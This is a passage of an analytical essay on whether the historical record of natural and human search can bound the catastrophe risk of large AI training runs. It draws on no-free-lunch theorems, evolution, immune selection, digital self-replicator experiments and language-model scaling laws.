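A guessing puzzle shows what a designer can gain. Someone picks a secret string of 100 zeros and ones, and a program guesses strings until it finds the right one. There are 2^100 possible strings, or about 1.3 × 10^30, so blind guessing takes about 10^30 tries on average. At a billion billion guesses per second, that would take about 40,000 years.

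Now suppose each proposal gets a score equal to the number of correct bits. The program starts with any string and records its score. It flips the first bit, keeps the change if the score goes up, and flips the bit back if the score goes down. It then does the same with each remaining bit.

With four bits, for example, the secret string might be 1011 and the first guess 0000, which scores 1. Flipping the first bit gives 1000, which scores 2, so the program keeps the change. It then tries 1100, which scores 1, and undoes that change. Next it tries 1010, which scores 3, and finally 1011, which scores 4. The search takes five evaluations, one for the first guess and one for each bit, so for 100 bits, 101 evaluations are enough.

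If the program learns only whether the whole string is right, this advantage disappears. A wrong guess eliminates one string out of 10^30 and gives no hint about what to try next. The best any method can do is avoid repeating itself. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of evaluations for every non-repeating method, clever or not:

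average evaluations = (number of candidates + 1) / (number of solutions + 1)

Finding the one solution among 2^100 candidates by checking them without repeats takes about 6 × 10^29 tries on average, half as many as blind guessing. If a million of the candidates were solutions, the average would fall to about 10^24.

Between these extremes, the program might learn how many blocks of the string are completely right. It can then work on one block at a time, but within each block it has to guess blindly.

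| Feedback on each guess | Evaluations needed, at most |
|---|---|
| Number of right bits | 101 |
| Number of right 10-bit blocks | About 10,000 |
| Number of right 50-bit blocks | About 2 × 10^15 |
| Whether the whole string is right | About 10^30 |

The difficulty of a search depends mostly on the longest stretch without feedback. Finding a 1,000-bit string with a score for every bit takes 1,001 evaluations, far fewer than finding a 100-bit string scored in two blocks of 50.

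This example gives values for k, the factor by which an operation in a search may be more dangerous than one in nature. Suppose that hitting the secret string causes the disaster, and that checking a string takes the same work whichever method proposed it. Each check in a search is then about 10^28 times as likely to hit the string as a blind guess if the feedback scores every bit, but only about twice as likely if the feedback is all-or-nothing. So k can be far larger than the trillion in the earlier example or as small as about 2, depending on the problem.

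### No free lunch

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A problem here is any way of giving each candidate a score. If f is a problem, m the number of different candidates tried, and a and b two methods, then:

sum over all f of P(scores seen | f, m, a) = sum over all f of P(scores seen | f, m, b)

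Averaging over all problems amounts to giving every candidate its score at random. The scores a program has already seen then carry no information about the next one, so no way of choosing the next candidate is better than any other. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares a method that always moves towards better scores with one that always moves towards worse ones. If wins are weighted by their size, each method beats the other on as many problems as it loses.

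It is easy to construct a problem on which the bit-flipping program fails. Suppose the score is the number of wrong bits, except that the secret string itself gets the highest score. The program will keep every change that makes its guess worse, and will almost always end up with all 100 bits wrong. A programmer who knew how the score worked would reverse every bit at the end and get the secret string. Wolpert and Macready make the general point that structure in a problem doesn't help unless the searcher knows what it is and builds it into the method.

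A defender of premise 4 might conclude that directed search is no better than chance after all. That would follow if the problems people work on were a random draw from all possible ones. Wolpert says that the theorems in no way recommend this assumption, which he uses as a mathematical tool. His more useful result is a formula for how well a method does in a world where problem f turns up with probability P(f):

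expected performance = sum over all f of P(f) × performance on f

A method does well if it suits the problems that are likely to turn up. Wolpert and Macready call this being "aligned" with them.

Igel and Toussaint explain that, for a set of equally likely problems, all non-repeating methods tie if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the set. The all-or-nothing puzzles meet this condition, because a shuffle only changes which string wins. The puzzles that score every bit don't meet it, because strings that differ in one bit have scores that differ by one, and almost any shuffle destroys that pattern.

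Sets that meet the condition are rare. With two-bit strings and scores of 0 or 1, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of problems meet it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) similarly finds that when candidates are real numbers, such as temperatures or lengths, the tie holds only in a few extreme cases that matter little in practice. But even without a tie, a searcher's advantage may be slight, and the absence of a tie doesn't show which method has the advantage.

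Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, says that computer optimization works because the problems people want to solve tend to resemble one another. Some people who worry about AI argue that almost none of the possible minds would share human values, so an artificial mind is almost certain to be hostile. Gyges replies that developers don't draw minds at random. They start from human data and earlier systems, and they can study what they have before taking the next step. He concludes only that the size of the space of possible minds can't show that AI is dangerous, not that AI is safe. The same reply applies to the opposite argument, that the space is too large for anyone ever to find something dangerous in it.

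The theorems also leave out a large part of what a designer does. They cover black-box search, in which a program learns about a problem only by trying complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready explicitly exclude methods that use the value of partial solutions. A designer with a good theory can reject most candidates without trying them. If a theory of how the secret string was made fixed 80 of its 100 bits, finding the other 20 would take at most about a million guesses, even with all-or-nothing feedback, and each further bit the theory fixed would halve that number.

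### Which dangers have structure that a searcher can use

Developing the atomic bomb was closer to solving the puzzle with a score for every bit. Before Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in 1942, they measured how neutrons multiplied in smaller piles of uranium and graphite. None of those piles could sustain a chain reaction, but each helped them work out how large and how pure the next one should be. They also knew from theory what to measure. Expertise in a different problem didn't help. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and had long experience with naval weapons, declared "as an expert in explosives" that the bomb would never go off.

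Ice-9 would probably be much harder. A slightly wrong seed might melt, and the experimenter would learn little from it. That makes a good model more important, but even water is difficult to predict. Physicists know the quantum equations that govern its molecules, but as far as Nielsen knows, nobody has used them to derive the ordinary equations for how water flows. The laws of physics may also rule out Ice-9, in which case no searcher could make it, however intelligent. The physicist at Ask a Mathematician notes that even the pressure at the bottom of the Mariana Trench is far too low for any known form of ice except the ordinary one.

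Proteins fall in between. In his 2026 essay, Nielsen calls protein design the best existing example of a predictive model helping people explore a space of designs. AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and its successors are now accurate enough to be useful for design, though they still have significant limits. Virus design is less advanced, and Nielsen finds biologists sharply divided over how far it will go. He thinks progress is fast enough to take the goal seriously. Many groups are working on models for virus design because the same models would help people design gene therapies.

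### Barriers that intelligence does not remove

Nielsen distinguishes three barriers to discovery: intellectual, resource and experimental.

The intellectual barrier is the difficulty of finding the right idea. Many problems, including some in mathematics and engineering, have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Nielsen expects even a superintelligence to have trouble with the hardest of these. The all-or-nothing puzzle is an extreme case, since checking a guess is trivial but thinking doesn't improve the next guess.

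The resource barrier is the cost of equipment and materials. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in the 1960s, but physicists still needed an enormous accelerator to find it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. According to Nielsen, at least two people have since produced plausible designs for home-made nuclear weapons. The uranium or plutonium remains hard to get, so most of the protection remains even after someone solves the intellectual problem.

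The experimental barrier is the need to observe the world. In Nielsen's example, someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power still couldn't work out that human bodies use DNA, because this depends on how life happened to evolve. The same is true of climate, psychology and pandemics. Whether a virus spreads, for instance, depends partly on its hosts' immune systems. A searcher may therefore have to wait for experiments, however fast it thinks.

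But a directed search still beats chance when experiments are slow. If each evaluation of the 100-bit string took a month, the program described above would need more than eight years. It could finish in a month if 101 laboratories tested the starting string and all 100 one-bit changes at once, whereas blind guessing would be hopeless even with a billion laboratories.

People have also already made many of the necessary observations. When the Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on about 128,000 genomes, it left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Nielsen reports that the model performs extremely poorly when asked to generate viruses that infect humans. The cause is missing data, and he thinks further training on those viruses would almost certainly fix it. Because that data is already in databases, this barrier is much weaker than one that depends on experiments nobody has done.

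Where accurate theories already exist, people can discover a lot by thinking. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. Its inventors worked it out from existing ideas about computation. Nielsen once suggested that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out how to make nuclear weapons without many experiments. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the Sun alone was reason to suspect that very large explosions were possible, since nobody could explain what powered it. Nielsen grants that intelligent beings can sometimes infer a surprising amount from little evidence. But a superintelligence that suspected such explosions were possible would still have been far from knowing which metal to purify.

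### What the oceans' record rules out

Nature's record can count against a design, but only if chance would probably have found it. Let q be the probability we gave to Ice-9 being possible before looking at the record, and c the chance that it would have formed by now if it were possible. After we learn that it has never formed, the probability becomes:

P(possible | never formed) = q(1 − c) / [q(1 − c) + (1 − q)]

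Suppose q is 1 in 100. In the earlier calculation, a seed of 50 molecules would have formed about three times, which makes c about 97 per cent. The probability that Ice-9 is possible then drops to about 1 in 3,000. If the seed needs 60 molecules, c is almost zero and the probability stays at 1 in 100. Ice-9 is very unlikely to form by accident in the next thousand years in either case, but the oceans' history gives a designer much reason to give up only if the seed needs 50 molecules.

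If Ice-9 had formed on Earth, there might be nobody here to notice, so Europa is a better test. Planetary scientists think Europa still has a liquid ocean under its ice, and an Ice-9 seed there would have frozen that ocean without harming anyone on Earth.

Even a simple danger can be missing from nature's record if nature never supplies the right conditions. Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand is meant as an example, although he has made only basic checks of the chemistry. A critical mass of pure uranium is a real one, since ordinary geological processes don't produce bomb-grade metal. People who search on purpose create such conditions, and they can then have accidents that nature's record does not bound, as the designers of Castle Bravo did. The closest thing to Ice-9 that Nielsen finds in the Earth's past is the rise of oxygen, and even that came from evolution, which is itself a kind of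 search.

None of this makes Ice-9 or an easy nuclear weapon likely, and Nielsen says he isn't suggesting that it does. He expects that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, because there are far too many of them. The oceans' record limits the chance of Ice-9 forming by accident. To put a similar limit on the chance of someone designing it, one would need to know whether a working seed exists, how much designers could learn from a partial success, and how good the available models of water are.

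## Natural processes that search: evolution, immune systems and brains

Storms and gases perform most of nature's operations, but evolution, immune systems and brains do search. They produce candidates, test them and keep the ones that do better. A defender of the argument from nature can therefore rely on these processes alone, because they have been searching for a very long time and humans have survived.

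### Natural selection

Evolution generates candidates by copying DNA imperfectly. When a bacterium divides, one of its daughters may carry a changed letter in a gene. The test is whether that daughter survives and divides in turn. In a patient taking an antibiotic, a daughter whose changed gene helps it pump the drug out of its cell will leave more descendants than its neighbours. The descendants inherit the change, so the next round of copying errors starts from the improved version. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants in present conditions, so it can't favour a mutation for what it might lead to later.

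Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure the effect of selection in bits. They compare how likely each evolutionary outcome is with selection and without it. If selection fixes n letters of DNA that would otherwise have been random, it has accumulated 2n bits, because each letter has four possible values. They also prove a limit on how fast the bits can accumulate. For organisms that reproduce asexually, the limit is:

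average gain per generation ≤ N × average of C

C = sum of xᵢ × wᵢ × log₂ wᵢ

Here N is the size of the population, xᵢ is the share of it with genotype i, and wᵢ is that genotype's expected number of offspring relative to the average. Suppose half of a population of 1,000 bacteria leave 10 per cent more offspring than average and the other half leave 10 per cent fewer. C is then about 0.007, so selection can add at most about 7 bits in that generation. Doubling the amount of chemistry inside each bacterium would not change this limit.

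How far selection gets also depends on how genes interact. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a standard model in which a population starts with a random genome and improves by one mutation at a time. If each letter affects fitness independently, the population eventually reaches the best possible genome, which for a genome of 5 million letters means changing about three-quarters of them. If each letter's effect depends on all the others, the population gets stuck after only about 17 improvements, because every remaining single change would lower fitness. Real organisms lie somewhere between the first case, which resembles the guessing puzzle that scores every bit, and the second, which is much closer to the all-or-nothing puzzle.

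### Antibodies

The immune system runs a faster version of the same process. B cells are white blood cells that carry receptors on their surface and can later release them as antibodies. After an infection or vaccination, B cells that bind to part of the invader gather in clusters called germinal centres. *Inference of germinal center evolutionary dynamics via simulation-based deep learning* describes how these cells multiply and mutate their receptor genes in the "dark zone", then compete in the "light zone". Cells that bind the target more strongly tend to have more descendants. The cycle repeats for several weeks.

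In *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026) observed this search repeatedly from the same starting point. They engineered mice so that the B cells in each germinal centre began with an identical receptor, and sequenced 8,744 cells from 119 germinal centres. They also measured the effect of nearly every possible single amino-acid change to the receptor. Fewer than 4 per cent of the changes at least doubled binding strength. About 36 per cent at least halved either binding strength or the amount of receptor on the cell's surface.

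Even so, binding improved in 117 of the 119 germinal centres. The typical cell bound about 7 times as strongly as the original after 15 days and 10 times as strongly after 20. When DeWitt and colleagues simulated the same family trees with mutation but no selection, binding fell to about a third of its original strength by day 15 and a fifth by day 20.

The search also missed many useful changes. DeWitt and colleagues looked for 104 especially helpful changes in the best 30 cells, one from each of 30 germinal centres. Of these changes, 64 required more than one DNA letter to mutate within the same three-letter unit, and only one of the 64 turned up. Longer immune responses, lasting ten weeks, didn't produce the missing ones either. A cell with only some of the mutations needed for a useful change gains no advantage from them, so selection can't guide the search until the change is complete.

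### Planning brains

A brain can test a plan without carrying it out. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024), Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar modeled how this could work by training small neural networks to find their way through mazes. At each step, a network could either move or simulate a path of up to eight moves. If the simulated path reached the goal, the network became more likely to take it. Otherwise, it became less likely to.

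The trained networks used imagination on about 30 per cent of their steps. They used it most in the situations where 94 human volunteers paused longest in the same mazes. The imagined paths also resembled brain activity that other researchers had recorded in rats in a similar maze. These similarities make the model plausible but don't establish that brains plan this way. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes the current understanding of how plans form as incomplete, although the dominant view is that the brain samples one action after another.

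People usually search very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge 121 board games, almost all new to them. A model that looks only one move ahead and simulates about six complete games accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in people's predictions of who would win. A model that searches about five moves deep accounted for 65 per cent, though it examines some 500 times as many positions. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* lists other proposed shortcuts, such as dropping a whole line of thought as soon as one step looks unpromising.

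A brain selects for predicted reward, which might be food, a won game, a cure or a weapon. Natural selection has only one criterion and a germinal centre improves only one trait, but people can pursue almost any goal and change it within seconds. They can also reject a fatal plan without carrying it out. This makes human planning the natural process most similar to the directed search that worries people about AI.

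### The bound for human brains alone

Suppose, then, that only human thought counts as relevant. Some 10^11 people have ever lived. If the average life lasted about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, and a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, all the brains in history have performed about 10^35 operations. By the rule of three, the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe is at most 3 × 10^-35. For a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the bound is:

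5 × 10^26 × 3 × 10^-35 = 1.5 × 10^-8

The bound is about one in 70 million. At 10^13 operations per second it rises to about one in 700,000, and at 10^17 it falls to one in 7 billion. All of this thinking took place when there were people who could have been killed, so the short span of human history doesn't weaken the bound as it did for nature as a whole, though observer selection still applies.

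So counting only directed operations does not defeat the argument. The bound reaches 1, and becomes useless, only if no more than 1.5 × 10^27 operations count. That is about 1,500 human lifetimes of thought, and few people would claim that so few lives have contained any real search.

### Many weak searchers and one strong one

The objector must therefore also assume that the danger depends on how powerful a single coordinated searcher is. If so, we couldn't put a limit on the danger from a strong searcher by adding up many weak ones, just as we can't put a limit on the danger from a critical mass of uranium by adding up smaller, separate lumps.

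The 100-bit puzzle shows why this might be true. If 101 people each check one random string, the chance that any of them finds the secret one is about 1 in 10^28. If they coordinate their checks and get a score for every bit, as in the example of the 101 laboratories, 101 checks are enough to solve the puzzle. Coordination would hardly help if the feedback were all-or-nothing. The premise is therefore plausible for problems like building an atomic bomb, where one group's partial results help the next.

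By the earlier figures, one brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times as large. If each brain counts as a separate searcher, no human searcher has come near that size, so 10^11 safe human lives are no evidence about whether a searcher that large would be safe.

But people work on problems together. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its height, and three years of their thought would come to about 10^28 operations, roughly 25 times as many as the training run used. Most of them built and ran factories. If only 5,000 did the scientific and design work, the total is about the same as the training run's. Either way, people have already carried out a coordinated search on this scale. Companies, armies and scientific fields have pooled even more thought over longer periods.

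A defender can use this to rebuild the argument with pools of brains as the trials. Dividing 10^35 operations into pools of 5 × 10^26 gives 200 million trials, and 3 divided by 200 million is 1.5 × 10^-8, the same bound as before. But this assumes that all human thought took place in coordinated efforts of that size, when most of it went into things like cooking, gossip and looking after children. If there have been a thousand such efforts, the bound is 0.3 per cent, and if there have been a hundred, it is 3 per cent. The example of societies does give the argument relevant trials, but so few that the bound rises by a factor of hundreds of thousands or more.

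A society is also probably less coordinated than a single searcher would be. People pass on ideas slowly, through speech and writing, and much of what an expert knows is lost when they die. People also have their own aims. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, for example, left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany was not going to build a bomb. AI systems might not have these limits. Nielsen points out that anyone who could create one artificial John von Neumann, the mathematician who contributed to both the bomb and the computer, could make many copies. Whether those copies would work together better than people do depends on the systems themselves, so we can't settle it from human history.

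Rivalry limits what human groups can do, too. When one country develops a new weapon, clever people in other countries look for defences or build the same weapon. The human record is good partly because no group has stayed far ahead of all the others for long, and to that extent it offers little reassurance about a searcher without equals. The objector's premise is more convincing as a claim about power relative to everyone else, and the history of other species living alongside people provides some evidence for that version.

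### The animals and people who disappeared

About 50,000 years ago, the continents had some 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of large animals, including mammoths, giant ground sloths and marsupials the size of a rhinoceros. Nearly 100 of these were gone by 10,000 years ago. Scientists have argued for decades over how much of this was due to hunting and how much to climate. In Australia and the Americas, many of the losses followed the arrival of people, and the same animals had survived earlier swings in climate. But the American losses also coincided with rapid warming at the end of the last ice age, and the dates are often too uncertain to say which came first.

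Islands provide clearer cases. Polynesians settled New Zealand around 1300, and within about two centuries all nine species of moa, large flightless birds, were extinct. Few researchers doubt that people were responsible.

Operation counts would not have predicted these extinctions. Perhaps 4 million people were alive at the end of the ice age, and their brains would have performed about 4 × 10^21 operations per second. Cotra's estimate for all animals with nervous systems at a typical time is 10^25, about 2,500 times as many. A mammoth's brain was also larger than a human's. But people had language, tools and plans that they could pass on. If people did cause most of the losses, the extinctions support the idea that a searcher far ahead of its neighbours is dangerous to them. They also show that its power can't be inferred from its share of the operations.

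The Neanderthals are a more uncomfortable case because they were people too. They disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago, within a few thousand years of the arrival of modern humans. Researchers disagree about whether the cause was competition, climate, disease or the small size of Neanderthal groups. Most people outside Africa inherit about 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, so the disappearance was not complete. It was still a catastrophe for the Neanderthals, and it is missing from the record only because the definition is limited to catastrophes for civilization and for people as a whole.

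### Oxygen

Evolution has also produced dangerous organisms. About 2.4 billion years ago, the atmosphere contained only traces of oxygen. Cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight, changed this by releasing oxygen as waste. Nielsen thinks the gas very likely poisoned many other forms of life and caused a mass extinction. He calls this perhaps the first victory on Earth of a "grey goo", an imagined swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything around it.

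Geologists are fairly confident about when oxygen rose. Older rocks contain a pattern of sulphur isotopes that forms only when the air has almost no oxygen, and the pattern disappears between about 2.4 and 2.3 billion years ago. They are less sure when cyanobacteria began making oxygen, and some think it was hundreds of millions of years earlier. If so, other microbes had a long time to adapt.

The mass extinction is inferred from the harm oxygen does to many microbes that live without it today. Microbes rarely leave fossils that could be used to count the lost species. Some researchers also link the oxygen to a severe ice age, because it would have destroyed methane that kept the planet warm, though the timing is disputed. The microbes that lost out were those that could not tolerate oxygen and had no refuge from it. Their relatives still live in mud and in animal guts. Animals could evolve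 only because of the oxygen, so people benefited from it.

If the oxygen from cyanobacteria caused a mass extinction, that counts against the premise that only a single powerful searcher is dangerous. Selection favored a better source of energy, and the poisonous oxygen was a by-product. A slow, blind search found a chemical process with enormous side effects, and ordinary reproduction spread it around the planet without any coordination among the bacteria.

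### Weapons and near misses

Human search has also produced weapons that could kill most people, and the argument is about events of that kind. In 1945 two atomic bombs killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a catastrophe for those cities but not for civilization. By the mid-1980s, the world's nuclear powers had about 70,000 warheads, and they still have about 12,000. Climate modellers have estimated that smoke from a large nuclear war could cause famines that kill billions. Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise high enough to block sunlight for years.

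Nielsen concludes from the history of the nuclear build-up that people "only just barely escaped" a large-scale nuclear war. In September 1983, for example, Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Under the rule of three, that night counts as a safe trial, the same as a night when nothing happened. But a record with several close calls is weaker evidence of safety than the same record without them, because small changes would have led to disaster.

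The rule is almost as insensitive to actual disasters. Suppose we count the extinctions of the large mammals, the moa and the Neanderthals as three catastrophes caused by human brains. With three events instead of none, the 95 per cent upper bound rises from 3/N to about 7.8/N, and the bound for the training run rises from 1.5 × 10^-8 to about 3.9 × 10^-8, which still looks negligible. The bound stays this low because the formula treats each disaster as the result of one unlucky operation among 10^35. But the operations were not independent. People who could hunt one moa could hunt them all, so once a group had the ability to cause a disaster, the disaster was far more likely than the group's share of the operations would suggest.

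### From random programs to selection

Since evolution itself began in undirected chemistry, it matters how readily undirected computation turns into selection.

Earlier experiments with evolving programs often avoided this question. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Tom Ray started his virtual world Tierra with a self-copying program he had written, while John Koza found self-copying programs by random search. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 characters. Only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions, such as moving along the string or copying a character. In each round, the computer joined random pairs of programs end to end, ran each pair for up to 8,192 steps, and separated them again. The programs could overwrite themselves and each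 other, and nothing rewarded copying or any other behaviour.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected this by compressing the contents, since a soup full of copies shrinks far more than a soup of noise. They then tried to find out where the copiers came from:

| Set-up | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|
| Random start, 16,000 rounds, with mutations | 40 per cent |
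| The same, without mutations and with a fixed pattern of pairings | About 50 per cent |
| Random start, 128 rounds | 3 in 1,000 |
| One hand-written copier added at the start, 128 rounds | 22 per cent |

The short runs suggest that few takeovers began with a copier already there by chance, and the runs without mutations show that takeovers didn't require random changes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the programs produced copiers mainly by modifying themselves and one another.

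Later work by some of the same researchers partly undercuts this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a test that recognizes an individual copier before it spreads. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first copier appeared, compared with about 29 million when programs were drawn completely at random. But when half the characters drawn were instructions, random drawing took only 450,000 programs, and a small further adjustment reduced this to 94,000. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way of finding copiers, and chance can supply the first one. But a copier can take over only by interacting with other programs and copying itself onto them, and selection begins when it starts to spread this way.

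The experiments support the idea that raw computation can produce selection without anyone setting a goal. In 40 per cent of the runs, this took at most about 9 × 10^12 steps, far fewer than any estimate for nature. But the rules matter more than the number of steps. In a version of the Forth programming language where a single character can copy itself, almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, there was no takeover after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 characters long, and a variant that allowed a 25-character copier had no takeover either. As with the Ice-9 seeds, a somewhat longer recipe can be too unlikely to arise by chance. Ordinary computers also stop programs from overwriting one another, so the conditions of this experiment do not occur by accident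 in a data centre.

The ability to copy itself doesn't give a program any other skill. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, tried to produce self-copying and another skill together, using random programs for the Z80, a real processor. They gave each program a formula to calculate. A program that succeeded could interact with another in every round, while one that failed did so only 30 per cent of the time. Programs emerged that could both copy themselves and calculate the formula.

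The first copiers made the soup worse at arithmetic, because they used all 32 characters of a program for copying and displaced the programs that could calculate. More compact copiers later took over and left room for other code. Here Cicala and colleagues had supplied the target, but even that was often not enough. Populations given a single difficult formula consistently failed to make progress, even when the researchers rewarded partial success. Populations solved the hard formulas reliably only when neighbouring populations were working on easier ones and programs could occasionally cross between them.

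## Whether operation counts predict what AI systems can do

Among AI models built in much the same way, more training operations usually mean a more capable model. AI developers therefore plan their largest training runs by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), and several governments use the same count to decide which models to regulate. But operation counts are a poor guide to which soup of programs will produce one that copies itself, or which species will survive when another arrives.

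### How loss falls with training compute

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over many tokens. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of e^−2, or about 14 per cent.

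Developers can estimate the number of operations before training a model. Training uses about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text, so the training compute C for a model with N parameters and D tokens is about 6 × N × D. Training a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens takes about 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that loss falls along a regular curve as this number rises. The textbook-style survey *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form of such a scaling law:

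L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. Researchers find the positive constants A and α by fitting the curve to training runs. The exponent α is usually small. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all published studies that leave out L∞ get an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

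The improvement is slow but predictable. OpenAI used models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, registered a forecast before its largest run, which used 10^23 FLOP. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the forecast was within 0.2 per cent of the final loss and took 1/300 of the run's compute.

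The word "law" is too strong, though. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and training text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to show it. With ten times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much text, while Hoffmann's multiplies both by 3.2. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) re-examines both results and finds that power laws fit the loss well, and better than exponential curves, when only the model's size or only the amount of text changes. To describe how the loss depends on size and text together, it recommends replacing the Chinchilla formula with a curve fitted by a neural network.

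These disagreements are about the exact shape of the curve, and all sides accept that loss falls as compute rises. But each curve describes only one way of building models, so researchers who try a different design fit a new curve and compare it with the old one, as *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does for models that don't generate tokens one after another.

### From loss to abilities

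Loss is easier to forecast than abilities. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tested Marin's models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Models trained with less than about 10^22 FLOP solved almost none of them, while the 10^23 FLOP model solved 25.9 per cent. A standard curve fitted to models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP underestimated the 10^23 FLOP model's score by 13 percentage points. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOP reduced the error only to 12 points.

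Van Adrichem and colleagues got a better forecast by letting a stronger model, which had seen the solution, influence a small model's choice of each token. With enough of this help, even the weakest models solved some problems, and accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of training. They fitted one formula to these scores and used it to predict the large model's score with no help. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, though it used no model trained with more than 10^20 FLOP.

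The GSM8K scores also show why we can't simply add up FLOP from separate runs. A thousand runs of 10^20 FLOP use as many operations as one run of 10^23, but they produce a thousand models that can solve almost none of the problems. Someone who had seen only the small runs, and applied the rule of three to that long record of failures, would have put a very low upper bound on the chance that the next 10^23 FLOP would produce a model that could do school maths.

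Compute also predicts a good deal about how models from different developers perform. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Ten times as much compute multiplied a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2. A model that got half the questions right would be expected to get about 69 per cent right with ten times the compute.

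The share of performance that compute explains depends on which models are compared. For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute. Across all 809 models, it explains only 32 per cent of the differences in performance. Some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. Even among models from the same developer, one at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

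Compute matters most among the top models partly because it varied so much there. The best model at the end of the period, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start, so even a 41-fold difference in efficiency mattered less. The data end five months before OpenAI released GPT-4.5's successor, which did not follow this pattern.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI usually trained each new generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than even GPT-4.5. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either model, so this is an outside estimate.

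GPT-5 was clearly more capable than GPT-4.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, and GPT-5 in its "high" setting scores 2.65. The gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about as large as a typical year of progress by the best models. By the paper's rough conversion from scores to task length, GPT-5 could complete tasks about eight times as long as GPT-4.5 could.

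To see how surprising this is, suppose OpenAI had kept its methods fixed. Ho and colleagues estimate from three families of Meta's Llama models that capability rises by 0.168 × ln(r) when compute rises by a factor of r. Getting from 2.09 to 2.65 would then take:

r = e^(0.56/0.168) ≈ 28

So GPT-5 would have needed about 28 times the compute of GPT-4.5. The slope varies among the Llama families, and the multiple is 16 with the steepest slope and 106 with the shallowest, both far above 1.

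GPT-4.5 itself performed roughly as well as its compute would predict. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow assumes it used ten times GPT-4's compute and finds that it matched or slightly beat the trend in Meta's Llama 3 models. The formula above gives a similar result. Ten times the compute should raise GPT-4's score by 0.39 to 1.99, and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09. Scaling still worked, but OpenAI had found a different method that produced more improvement for the same money.

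That method was mostly a change in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Until late 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for the first stage, pre-training, as for post-training. They then used new techniques to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training compute to about a tenth without losing performance. In its example, a model that had cost $200 million in pre-training and $2 million in post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

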